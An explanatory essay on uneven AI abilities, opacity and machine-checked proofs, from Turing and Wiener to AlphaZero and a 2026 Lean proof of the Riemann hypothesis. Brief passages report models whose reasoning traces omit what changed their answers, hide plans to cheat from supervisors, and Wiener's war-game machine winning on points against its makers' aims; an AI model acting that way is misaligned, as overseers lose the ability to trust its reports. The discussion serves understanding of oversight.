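Some of the models' mistakes closely resemble people's. Many people accept the argument that all fish need water, salmon need water, and therefore salmon are fish. The argument is invalid, though its conclusion is true. Hardly anyone accepts the same argument about camels. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen et al., 2024) reports that models and people both did better on three kinds of logical problem when the content agreed with the logic.

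Other mistakes seem quite unlike those people make. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that are easy for people. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture are not steaming, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four closely related versions, to test whether a model that gets one right also gets the others right.

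The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. Those five averaged 85.8 per cent when a model had to be right on repeated tries and on all the versions in a group. Some drop was inevitable, because a model that is right 97 per cent of the time, with independent errors, will get four questions in a row right only about 89 per cent of the time.

The exam also doesn't measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because each group is built from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in May or June 2026. To qualify as easy for people, a question only had to be solvable by common sense or perception, and a person who worked through all 544 would surely make some mistakes too. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* also reports that models made significant progress in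 the six months before the launch.

Often, though, the models reason correctly from a misreading of the picture. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped far less with pictures than with text. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on 522 visual tasks and found a similar pattern. It attributed 53 per cent to misreading what was in the picture, 41 per cent to missing what the picture implied, such as a hidden object or a person's motive, and only 5 per cent to faulty logic.

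Such errors may not always be random. One question in the same test was whether two more white books would fit on a library shelf. According to Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered on all three attempts that there was too little space, although the gaps were visible. Elorian, which built the test with Scale AI, chose its examples to make a point, but the repeated failures suggest a systematic misreading. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which tests models on 2,876 short-answer questions about pictures, also reports consistent weaknesses on visual tasks that people find easy.

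A language model may solve research problems in mathematics and also assert that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Researchers call this unevenness *jagged intelligence*. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) contrasts it with human understanding, which generally grows smoothly from beginner to expert. Nguyen adds that it is unclear whether understanding in machines has to take a human form.

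To call language models' abilities "jagged" is to judge them by what people find easy. If we ranked tasks by how easily models do them, people's abilities would look jagged too, since people can count mugs without effort but can't translate between dozens of languages. Still, if models reached their answers by the same steps as people, the same tasks should tend to be easy for both, and this clearly isn't the case for tasks involving pictures.

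### If the answer depends on the level of description

Marr's distinction between levels implies that a model can resemble a person at one level and differ at another. Its procedure can also resemble a person's at one level of detail and differ at a finer or coarser one. Claude chooses a rhyme before writing the line, as a poet might, but it adds 36 and 59 in a way that few people would.

So we can't use a resemblance at one level as evidence for a resemblance at another. The length of a model's reasoning traces might help a publisher estimate which exam questions students will find hard, if someone has checked the estimates against real students. But neither the traces nor the features inside the network show how students solve those questions. They might suggest a hypothesis, which a psychologist would still have to test on people.

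Someone supervising an AI system can learn most from its reasoning trace when the task is too hard for the model to do without writing. A plan to cheat in the trace is good reason to investigate, but the supervisor learns less from not finding one, because the models in Young's experiment often left out things that had changed their answers.

The unevenness of models' abilities matters most when we use human tests to judge them. An employer who hires an accountant because she passed a professional exam doesn't also check that she can count the chairs in a room. In people, the first ability practically guarantees the second, and every exam for people relies on such links between abilities. With a language model, the employer would also have to test counting repeatedly.

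## What it means for behaviour to be beyond human understanding

A machine can work quite unlike a person and still be easy to understand. Nobody adds numbers the way a pocket calculator does, but an engineer can explain every step. People who say that an AI system is beyond human understanding must mean something more than that it is unlike us, and they usually mean one or more of five things:

- *Unpredictable output*: nobody can say in detail what the system will do without running it.
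- *Unexplained mechanism*: nobody can describe how the system gets from input to output well enough to say what would happen if some part of it changed.
- *No reason given*: the system produces an answer without stating any grounds for it.
- *A reason too long to take in*: the grounds exist, and a person could check any single step, but nobody can grasp the whole.
- *A missing concept*: the grounds are short enough, but stating them requires a concept that people don't have.

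A system can fit one of these descriptions and none of the others. It also matters whether more time or better tools might overcome the limit, or whether the limit holds in principle.

### Limits of practice and limits of principle

In 1950, Turing gave an example of unpredictable output from a small program he had written for the Manchester computer. Given any sixteen-figure number, the program returned another number within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from these outputs to predict the result for a number they had not tried. By contrast, loan applicants who know the rules of a bank's points system can work out their own scores.

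For any program that finishes, the limit on predicting what it will do is practical, since a person could carry out the same instructions with pencil and paper. But this could take far too long. A language model with 70 billion weights does roughly one multiplication per weight for each word it produces, so a person doing one multiplication a second would need about 2,200 years to predict one word. There is also a limit in principle, because Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. However, that result doesn't make any particular program unpredictable. People can also often predict the outcome without predicting the details. For example, anyone could have predicted that AlphaGo Zero would beat an amateur, even though nobody could have listed its moves in advance.

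People can also sometimes explain behaviour without being able to predict it, or the reverse. Deep Blue's builders could not have predicted most of its moves, but they could explain how it chose them, because they had written the procedure. A player who knows how to trick KataGo into losing a ring of stones can predict the blunder, but nobody has established what goes wrong inside the network. This limit on explanation seems to be practical too. Nguyen points out that mathematics and code specify a neural network completely, whereas a physicist's equations may not match the material they describe. People can inspect every part of the network, but they can't make sense of what they see. Anthropic's researchers managed to do so for one small piece of behaviour when they traced how Claude adds 36 and 59.

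AlphaGo gave no reason for move 37, while an expert system could list the rules behind its conclusions. A designer can easily make a system print an explanation, but it is much harder to make sure that the explanation is true, as Claude's account of carrying the one showed. People have the same difficulty. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, quotes the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge and the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who observed that a person very often classifies things on a basis "unknown even to himself". If giving no reason were enough to put behaviour beyond human understanding, much of our own behaviour would be beyond it too.

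The solution of draughts rests on an argument too long for a person to take in. It depends on a table of results for every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion in all, and reading one a second would take about 1.2 million years. Some machine proofs in mathematics are also too long for anyone to read, though Wang's proof of theorem 2.45 fits on three lines. The limit is practical if somebody might find a shorter argument, but in some cases none exists. Suppose a table answers yes or no for each of a million positions. There are 2^1,000,000 possible tables, but fewer than 2^999,990 descriptions that are more than ten bits shorter than the table itself. So fewer than one table in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

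The tables people care about, however, are not typical. The whole draughts table follows from rules that fit on a page. But a person can't use this short description, because getting an answer from the rules takes an enormous calculation.

People may be unable to follow an explanation because they lack a concept it depends on. An astronomer in ancient Greece could not have followed a correct explanation of the tides without the concept of gravitational attraction. Claude's reasoning from Dallas to Austin doesn't pose this problem, because people already have the concept of a state capital. The astronomer's limit was practical, since someone could have taught him about gravity. It would have been a limit in principle only if human minds could not form the concept at all, as a dog presumably can't form the concept of a prime number. Anyone who claimed to have found such a concept in a machine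 would have to explain how they recognised it.

### Turing, Wiener and Samuel

Turing didn't mind that a learning machine's teacher would be largely ignorant of what goes on inside it. He used this to argue against the view that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do. He also explained how a machine can learn new rules even though its rules settle everything it will ever do. He said the rules for learning stay fixed, while the rules the machine learns are more modest and hold only for a time. This describes a modern neural network well. Engineers write and understand the training procedure, but they mostly don't understand the weights it sets.

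Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), thought such ignorance was dangerous. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". His main evidence was a draughts program that learned from its own record of games and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction.

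Wiener accepted that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build eventually, but argued that they may do so too late. A driver who needs a few seconds to react can hit a wall before braking. The owner of a factory that makes bottles at the highest possible rate may go bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener also imagined a machine that learned to conduct a nuclear war by playing war games. If the scoring rules didn't match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

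Arthur Samuel of IBM, the programmer who lost to his own draughts program, replied in *Science* that September. In the extract reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and puts out only what people have put in, apart from an occasional malfunction. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

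Samuel never changed his mind. Commenting on another of Wiener's papers, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later concern with the dangers of automation "almost paranoid" and his fears largely unjustified. He thought people who shared these fears were blaming the computer for human failings.

KataGo is a good test of Samuel's argument. Its programmers supplied the rules of Go, a network design and a training procedure, and everything KataGo does follows from these and from the random numbers used in training. In that sense, KataGo produces only what was put into it. But the theorems of geometry follow from the axioms in the same way, and a person can write down the axioms without knowing the theorems.

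Samuel's claim about intentions is harder to defend. KataGo's programmers intended it to win, and capturing stones is a subsidiary aim that follows from winning. Nobody intended it to leave a ring of stones undefended. Samuel made an exception for malfunctions, but the computer running KataGo carries out every instruction correctly while it loses the ring. Nor is there a faulty instruction that a programmer could find and correct, as there was in Deep Blue. Samuel could widen the exception to cover every result that the programmer didn't intend, but then the claim that machines do only what their programmers intend would be true by definition and would reassure nobody.

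Samuel was right that a machine needs no will of its own to do any of this, though Wiener's comparisons with genies and magic brooms tend to obscure the point. Samuel was also right to hold people responsible, because people chose the training procedure and decided to use the result.

Wiener's claim that understanding comes late is true of trained networks. Claude 3.5 Haiku can add two numbers in about a second, but Anthropic's researchers published their explanation of how it does so only months after the company had released the model. The delay does harm only if something irreversible happens in the meantime, and Wiener's own example suggests that people can often prevent this without understanding how the machine makes its decisions, as the factory owner could by counting the bottles in the warehouse.

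However, stopping a machine is easier than correcting it. KataGo's developers knew about the ring trick, had plenty of time to fix it and could have switched KataGo off at any moment. But later attacks showed that they didn't understand the fault well enough to remove it. So Wiener's worry about understanding applies even when speed isn't a problem.

### Programs that nobody understands as a whole

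Programmers can stop understanding a program even if it does not learn. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum, who had written ELIZA, described large systems that grow over many years as successive teams patch them to deal with new problems. The original programmers leave and the documentation goes out of date. Eventually nobody can say why the system behaves as it does, and any major change is likely to break something. Weizenbaum was particularly concerned that institutions would go on relying on such systems for important decisions when nobody could explain or take responsibility for them.

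These systems are another problem for Samuel. Every instruction in them had a purpose, but the purposes came from hundreds of people, and no one person ever had all of them in mind. The limit is still practical, because a new team with enough time and money could read the code line by line and work out what each part is for. The team would have much less information to work from with a neural network, because no one chose its individual weights for a purpose, and the weights have no names or comments beside them.

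The sociologist Jenna Burrell separated three kinds of opacity in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016). First, a company or government may keep its methods secret. Second, most people can't read computer code, so a published program may mean nothing to them. Third, a machine learning system may be opaque even to experts with full access, because it combines a very large number of quantities in ways that don't correspond to human reasoning. A spam filter, for example, may give each of thousands of words a weight and add up the weights of the words in an email, which is not how a person recognises a fraudulent email.

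Burrell's distinction is useful because each kind of opacity has a different remedy. An auditor can get round secrecy, and education or good journalism can help people who can't read code. In both cases someone already understands the system, so it isn't beyond human understanding. Neither remedy works when even experts don't understand the system. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, which removes the secrecy but doesn't explain how the models work. OpenAI chooses not to publish even the number of layers in GPT-5.5. A company that says nobody can explain its system may be telling the truth about the weights while withholding much that people could easily understand.

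In a 2009 article on computer simulation, the philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person doesn't then know everything about it that is relevant to knowledge. He called it *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible ever to know all of this. Whether a process is epistemically opaque therefore depends on who is trying to understand it and when. A process that is opaque to a patient today may not be opaque to a doctor, or to the same patient in ten years.

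Whether a neural network is essentially opaque depends on which details count as relevant. Counting every multiplication is too strict, because an ordinary weather forecast would then be essentially opaque to any human being, just as a large network would. Engineers understand steam engines in terms of temperature and pressure, without following every molecule. They can do this because the differences between individual molecules average out, but the details of a trained network may not average out in the same way. The features that Anthropic's researchers labelled are an attempt to find equivalent quantities, and the attempt failed for most of the prompts they tried. Nobody has shown that a usable summary of a whole network exists or that one is impossible.

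### Michie's criteria and the chess endgame tables

Donald Michie, a British AI researcher who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, found a way to test whether people understand what a machine has learned. In a 1988 paper he set out three criteria for machine learning:

- *Weak*: the system uses data to improve its performance on later data.
- *Strong*: it also states what it has learned in explicit symbols, such as rules.
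- *Ultra-strong*: people who are taught what it has learned can use it to improve their own performance.

AlphaGo Zero meets only the weak criterion. A system that learns rules and prints them meets the strong one, even if nobody can use them. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton et al., 2018) explains that later definitions of machine learning tended to keep accuracy and drop comprehensibility because accuracy was easy to measure, and that this ultimately favoured statistical methods over symbolic ones.

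Michie had earlier described comprehensible knowledge as lying within a "human window". This window lies between knowledge that takes up too much memory for a person to use, like the draughts table, and knowledge that requires too much calculation, like the rules of draughts on their own. In *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, Michie (1982) treats making information intelligible to the user as an aim of machine learning, alongside making it more accurate or cheaper.

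Michie looked for knowledge outside this window in the last phase of chess, when only a few pieces remain. A programmer can work out a perfect table for such an *endgame* backwards:

1. List every possible arrangement of the pieces, and mark those in which a player is checkmated as lost for that player.
2. Mark a position as won if the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent.
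3. Mark a position as lost if every possible move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until nothing changes. The remaining positions are draws.

A chess player can look up the next move in an endgame table, and the method that produced it has only four steps. The table also gives a kind of reason for the move, which is that it forces a win in the fewest moves. But when the win is long, checking that reason means following far more variations than anyone can.

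Chess writers had believed since 1851 that, in the ending of king and two bishops against king and knight, the knight's side could draw by setting up a particular defence. In 1983 Ken Thompson, who built the chess computer Belle, computed a table showing that the bishops can break down this defence, and that the win can take up to 66 moves.

Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, report that A. J. Roycroft, whom they call the world's foremost endgame scholar, studied this ending and then took a test. He mastered at least part of it but could not master it all. They then turned to an ending they expected to be harder, two bishops against a queen, which has about a hundred million positions. They sent 13 grandmasters one of the longest winning lines and asked them to divide it into phases. Only three replied, and all three asked for their comments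 to be kept private.

Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the complexity of the problem had apparently awed the grandmasters. It may have, but busy players have other reasons to ignore such a request. Roycroft's result is better evidence, but it comes from one person, and he did learn a good deal. Neither result shows a limit in principle on human understanding, because an endgame table is hard to learn from. It gives the right move in every position but does not group the positions into types or show what the good moves have in common.

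Michie and Hayes-Michie wanted programs to supply those concepts and then teach them to experts. Their colleague Stephen Muggleton had written two programs, DUCE and CIGOL, that could invent intermediate concepts from raw data. The motive was partly safety, because Michie and Hayes-Michie considered it dangerous to automate tasks such as air-traffic control or nuclear accident warnings with rules that only a computer could interpret.

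Muggleton and his colleagues tested the ultra-strong criterion on people in the 2018 paper. Participants who saw only examples failed to work out a concept that involved relations between several things. Once given the definition a program had learned from such examples, they could apply it correctly. The concept was simple compared with anything in Thompson's tables, but the experiment shows that people can readily understand an idea they are bad at discovering.

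### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

One test of this kind used AlphaZero, which DeepMind built by applying AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go. It learned chess from the rules alone. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract concepts from AlphaZero that people didn't have and teach them to some of the world's best chess players.

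They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, preferred different moves. Whatever explained the difference must have been something that AlphaZero learned late in its training. For each position, AlphaZero's search provided a preferred line of play and some inferior ones. The researchers then looked for a pattern in the network's internal numbers that distinguished the preferred line:

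$$\min_{v}\ \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v\cdot z_t^{+} \;\ge\; v\cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every } t \le T$$

- *z⁺* and *z⁻* are the numbers in one layer of the network, *t* half-moves into the preferred line and an inferior line. The layer they mainly used has 16,384 numbers.
- *v* is the concept, a list of weights with one for each of those numbers. The products *v·z* measure how strongly the concept is present.
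- ‖*v*‖₁ is the total size of the weights. Keeping it small forces most of them to zero, so that the concept depends on as few numbers as possible.
- *T* is the length of the line.

An all-zero *v* would satisfy the condition as written, so a working program also has to exclude it. When a plan works by preventing something, the inequality is reversed.

This method produced many concepts, most of them useless, so the researchers filtered them twice. They first took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the right move in fewer than 20 per cent of a concept's example positions, trained it on some of the examples and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts. They then compared positions from AlphaZero's games with positions from grandmasters' games and kept only the concepts they could reconstruct more accurately from AlphaZero's, which eliminated 27.1 per cent of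 the rest.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a 2023 preprint by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, names the four grandmasters who took part as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, without any label or explanation of the concept. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

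| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because eight rises, three ties and two falls that add up to 11 extra puzzles give a standard error of at least 0.3 by the usual formula. The average gain would still be larger than chance usually produces, but by a much narrower margin.

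The more serious problem is that the article describes no control group, such as other grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions before trying the same final puzzles. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the four grandmasters learned particular concepts or just learned what sort of move tends to solve the puzzles. A player who has seen AlphaZero choose a quiet, odd-looking move a dozen times may start looking for such moves.

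Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that top players already search for surprising ideas and are less likely to be influenced this way. That is reasonable, though players who were finding only a quarter of AlphaZero's moves could still have adjusted a good deal. The researchers did use the right control when their students were neural networks. Networks trained on a concept's examples improved significantly more than those trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

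AlphaZero probably meets the part of Michie's ultra-strong criterion that requires people to perform better. It doesn't meet his strong criterion, because it stated nothing in symbols. The researchers chose the examples, and the grandmasters had to describe what they saw in their own words.

It is also doubtful that the concepts were new to people. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it further, to attack a knight, and tempted the opponent to drive the bishop away by advancing a pawn. The bishop then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen, but the pawn's advance had weakened the protection around the opponent's king. In one line, White could now give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

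The grandmaster had missed all this but, after seeing AlphaZero's line, called the bishop move clever because it provoked the pawn. That explanation uses only ideas that every strong player already has. Schut and colleagues reply that any description in ordinary language will resemble familiar concepts, because words are tied to existing ideas. This may be true, but then no such description could count as evidence against their claim that a concept is new.

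They rely instead on their numerical measure, which they obtained by feeding positions from AlphaZero's games and from human games into AlphaZero's network. In the layer they mainly used, the network's states varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. The difference shows that the two sets of games lead the network into somewhat different states, but not what grandmasters can or can't think of when they look at a board.

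AlphaZero's concepts also appear to overlap a good deal with ours. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) reports that many human chess concepts can be read off accurately from the network's internal numbers, although it was not trained on human games. The network therefore contains this information, but it may not use it as a player would. Even so, the finding makes it less likely that AlphaZero's understanding of chess is wholly foreign to people.

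Some of AlphaZero's strange moves may not involve a special concept. Schut and colleagues note in the preprint that AlphaZero had no incentive to win quickly and chose moves as if its opponent would play perfectly. Human players get tired, so they often simplify a winning position to finish the game safely, and in a drawn position they may set problems that an opponent could get wrong. A grandmaster might therefore understand one of AlphaZero's moves completely and still have good reasons not to play it.

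The preprint concludes that AlphaZero's extra knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The experiment supports this for the concepts that the grandmasters learned, if they did learn them. But it could not have shown that people are unable to learn a concept, because a failure would have had other explanations. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the teaching but missed it in a related puzzle afterwards. Schut and colleagues suggest that this concept may need more examples, and each player had seen only four.

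## Machine proofs that are checked but not understood

A mathematical proof usually shows both that something is true and why. For example, adding the odd numbers in order from 1 always gives a square number: 1 + 3 is 4, 1 + 3 + 5 is 9, and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 is 16. A student can prove this with a line of algebra and still find it surprising. She can see why it's true if she draws a square of dots and adds a border along two adjacent sides to make the next square, because the border always contains the next odd number of dots.

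A reader who wants to know why a theorem is true can study a short proof until she understands. In 1976 mathematicians had to decide how to judge a proof that nobody could read through.

### The four colour theorem

The four colour theorem states that any map can be coloured with four colours so that countries sharing a border have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, of the University of Illinois, began by supposing that the theorem is false, which means there is a smallest map that needs a fifth colour. This map can't contain a country with exactly three neighbours. If it did, a mapmaker could merge that country into one of them, colour the smaller map with four colours, and restore the country in a colour its neighbours don't use.

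Appel and Haken listed more complicated arrangements of countries, nearly 2,000 in all, and proved that the smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of them. They then used about 1,200 hours of computer time to show that it could not contain any of them, so no such map exists.

A reader can follow this plan in a few minutes but can't check all the cases by hand. According to Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, confidence in the proof grew gradually, helped by a simpler proof that still needed a computer.

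In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the four-color theorem meant changing the concept of proof. Mathematicians had always expected a proof to be *surveyable*, meaning that a person can read and grasp it as a whole. Nobody had surveyed the proof of this theorem, and Tymoczko thought the computer's part in it was more like an experiment. He imagined Martian mathematicians, one of them a genius called Simon. After proving many theorems in the ordinary way, Simon starts announcing results whose proofs are too long for anyone else to follow, and the Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought appealing to a computer has the same form, although we have better grounds for trusting the computer.

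The philosopher Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveyability is not part of what makes an argument a proof. He argued that we want to survey a proof so that we can check it, and a computer gives us another way to check. His reply is convincing on the question of truth, partly because people don't check proofs very reliably. An audience applauded Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem in 1993, and a reviewer later found a serious flaw that took another year to repair. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Live Science that some papers have 20 authors who each understand only their own part.

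But we also survey proofs to learn why the theorem is true, and a computer check can't replace that. Someone who trusts Appel and Haken's program knows that none of the 2,000 arrangements can occur, but has no single reason that covers them all.

### How Lean checks a proof

Tymoczko's Simon is a fairly good description of an AI system that writes proofs nobody can follow. Mathematicians don't have to accept a step on the system's authority, however, because they can have another program check the proof.

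The best-known program of this kind is Lean. Microsoft developed it in the early 2010s to check software, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. The user writes a *formal proof* in code that leaves nothing to the reader's judgement. A small part of Lean, the *kernel*, checks every step against a fixed set of rules and rejects any step that doesn't fit a rule exactly. For example, one rule allows anyone who has proved A and "if A then B" to conclude B. Unlike Wang's theorem-prover of 1960, the kernel doesn't look for proofs, and it checks a step the same way whether a person or an AI system wrote it.

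Checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287. Anyone who can multiply can confirm this without trusting Cole or knowing how he found the two numbers. In the same way, a mathematician can rely on the proof checker's kernel to check a proof without trusting the language model that found it or knowing how the model did so.

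The kernel could contain a mistake, and Lean has had bugs. But the kernel is small enough for other programmers to write versions in different languages. A false proof would have to get past all of them, and two programs written separately are unlikely to have the same bug. Nobody can do anything comparable for the AI system that wrote the proof, whose billions of weights came from training.

A kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. If someone defined "prime" wrongly, the kernel could accept a valid proof about some other kind of number. People therefore have to read the definitions and the final statement, but these are usually short even when the proof is very long.

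### The Navier-Stokes proof

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Engineers use them every day, but mathematicians didn't know whether a flow that starts out smooth can reach a point where the equations break down. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the answer, as it did for each of six other problems.

OpenAI announced a solution on 8 September 2026. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours and wrote around 130 billion tokens, the small units of text that language models produce. At OpenAI's public prices, this would have cost $6 million to $10 million. The manuscript is 166 pages long, very roughly a millionth of what the agents wrote. OpenAI also published a formal version, which Lean accepted.

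Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University who uses AI in his own research, said "the paper is not written for humans". He complained that it doesn't distinguish the important parts from the routine ones, or explain how one idea contributes to another. He thought it could help the field after serious rewriting. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said it had so far been very difficult to get any human understanding out of it.

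Length alone doesn't explain this. Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem, including the companion paper that completed it, takes up about 130 pages, and specialists learned a great deal from it. A reader can follow a proof of that length if its author has divided it into parts and explained what each part is for.

The problem was also within human reach. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, were nearing a solution with the help of AI tools. They built on several years of work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had constructed other flows that break down. Buckmaster told NPR that OpenAI's announcement forced him to publish preliminary results that were not very well written either, although he thought the introduction contained all the key ideas. In November, he and Alpöge announced a stronger result than OpenAI's, according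 to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

On the same day, 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It states that, apart from the negative even numbers, every point where the *zeta function*, which encodes the prime numbers, equals zero has a real part of ½.

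The hypothesis implies that a well-known formula for counting primes is never far wrong. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the formula gives about 78,628. The hypothesis guarantees that the error there is less than 550, and that it is similarly small for numbers far too large for any computer to check.

Alpöge published a four-page note and a Lean archive, but no paper. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the archive as 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines and 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with no comments to guide the reader. Alpöge worked on the problem with an internal version of Claude from 6 October to 16 November. He steered it towards a promising approach, but wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him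 as saying he was presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics".

Many reports added that a version in ordinary language came to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge later said the figure was a joke and apologised for the confusion, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. He also agreed with critics of the code: "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles".

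The day after the release, the volunteers and organisations behind Lean and its library, Mathlib, declared their "full confidence" in the proof. Their joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), gives four grounds:

1. Experts had carefully examined the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already in Mathlib.
2. Dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code without errors and obtained the same proof file.
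3. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem he proved is exactly the one stated in Mathlib.
4. Several kernels, written in different programming languages, had accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own proof that they can't accept a false one, provided that standard set theory is sound.

The first ground is stronger than it may look, because nobody could have adjusted the definition of the hypothesis to suit Alpöge's proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described the project that put the hypothesis into Mathlib.

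Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent kernel examined all 1,484,729 declarations the results depend on and found no errors. The proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. It also covers a more general version of the hypothesis, about primes in evenly spaced sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13.

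### What the proof does

Some of the ideas behind the proof are easier to explain than its length suggests. Maier traces the proof to a method that Sergei Stepanov used to prove a similar hypothesis about the number of solutions to certain equations in finite number systems. Stepanov constructed a polynomial with a zero repeated many times at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero repeated ten times, there are at most ten solutions.

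Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of vanishing ten times over. According to Maier, Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating this vanishing with a long chain of *theta lifts*. A theta lift is a known way of turning one highly symmetrical function into another. The chain gets longer as the proof deals with more primes.

Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, a Czech account of Rubinstein's explanation, describes a conflict between divisibility and size that is central to the proof. For example, a whole number divisible by 2²⁰ is either zero or at least 1,048,576 in size, so if we can show that its size is less than a million, it must be zero. The proof constructs much more complicated objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large, and uses this conflict to obtain the estimates it needs.

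Someone who understands this sketch of a strategy is in much the same position as a reader who knows Appel and Haken's plan. The hard part is showing that the objects exist and have both properties.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a compact version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. Both prove the same five theorems as the original. Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted the compact version.

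The rewrite kept about one line in 230, so Claude had written a much longer proof than the theorem required. The compact version would still fill roughly 1,900 pages at 40 lines a page. Mathematicians call the ratio of a formal proof's length to the ordinary proof's length the *de Bruijn factor*, as Computational Complexity (2026) notes. Nobody could calculate it for the Riemann hypothesis in November, because there was no ordinary proof to compare with the formal one.

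Several people immediately began to write one, mostly with AI assistance. Rubinstein's guide, which he wrote with Claude and two other AI systems, reached 265 pages within two days. It shows how the hypothesis follows from one main inequality, and reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses stated in classical terms. It doesn't completely prove any of the thirteen. Root.cz describes two longer accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, that follow the argument step by step, but says no independent human review of them is complete.

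A team at the University of Zagreb used its own AI platform to produce an article that srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a* presents as the first readable account of the whole proof. The team's leader, Siniša Slijepčević, said they had used a lot of AI and "some understanding" of the relevant mathematics. He thought the main achievement was giving the proof a clearer logical structure.

The shortest account is *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* by Olga Holtz (2026), a mathematician at Berkeley. It derives the hypothesis from the claim that a weighted sum over certain primes, measured only at fourth powers such as 1, 16 and 81, always stays below a certain limit. If the zeta function had a zero in the wrong place, the sum would sometimes rise above that limit.

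Holtz wrote her six-page note with help from ChatGPT, and she says it doesn't derive the required limit. As MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) points out, deriving this limit is the hardest part of the arithmetic, and readers still have to rely on the Lean proof for it.

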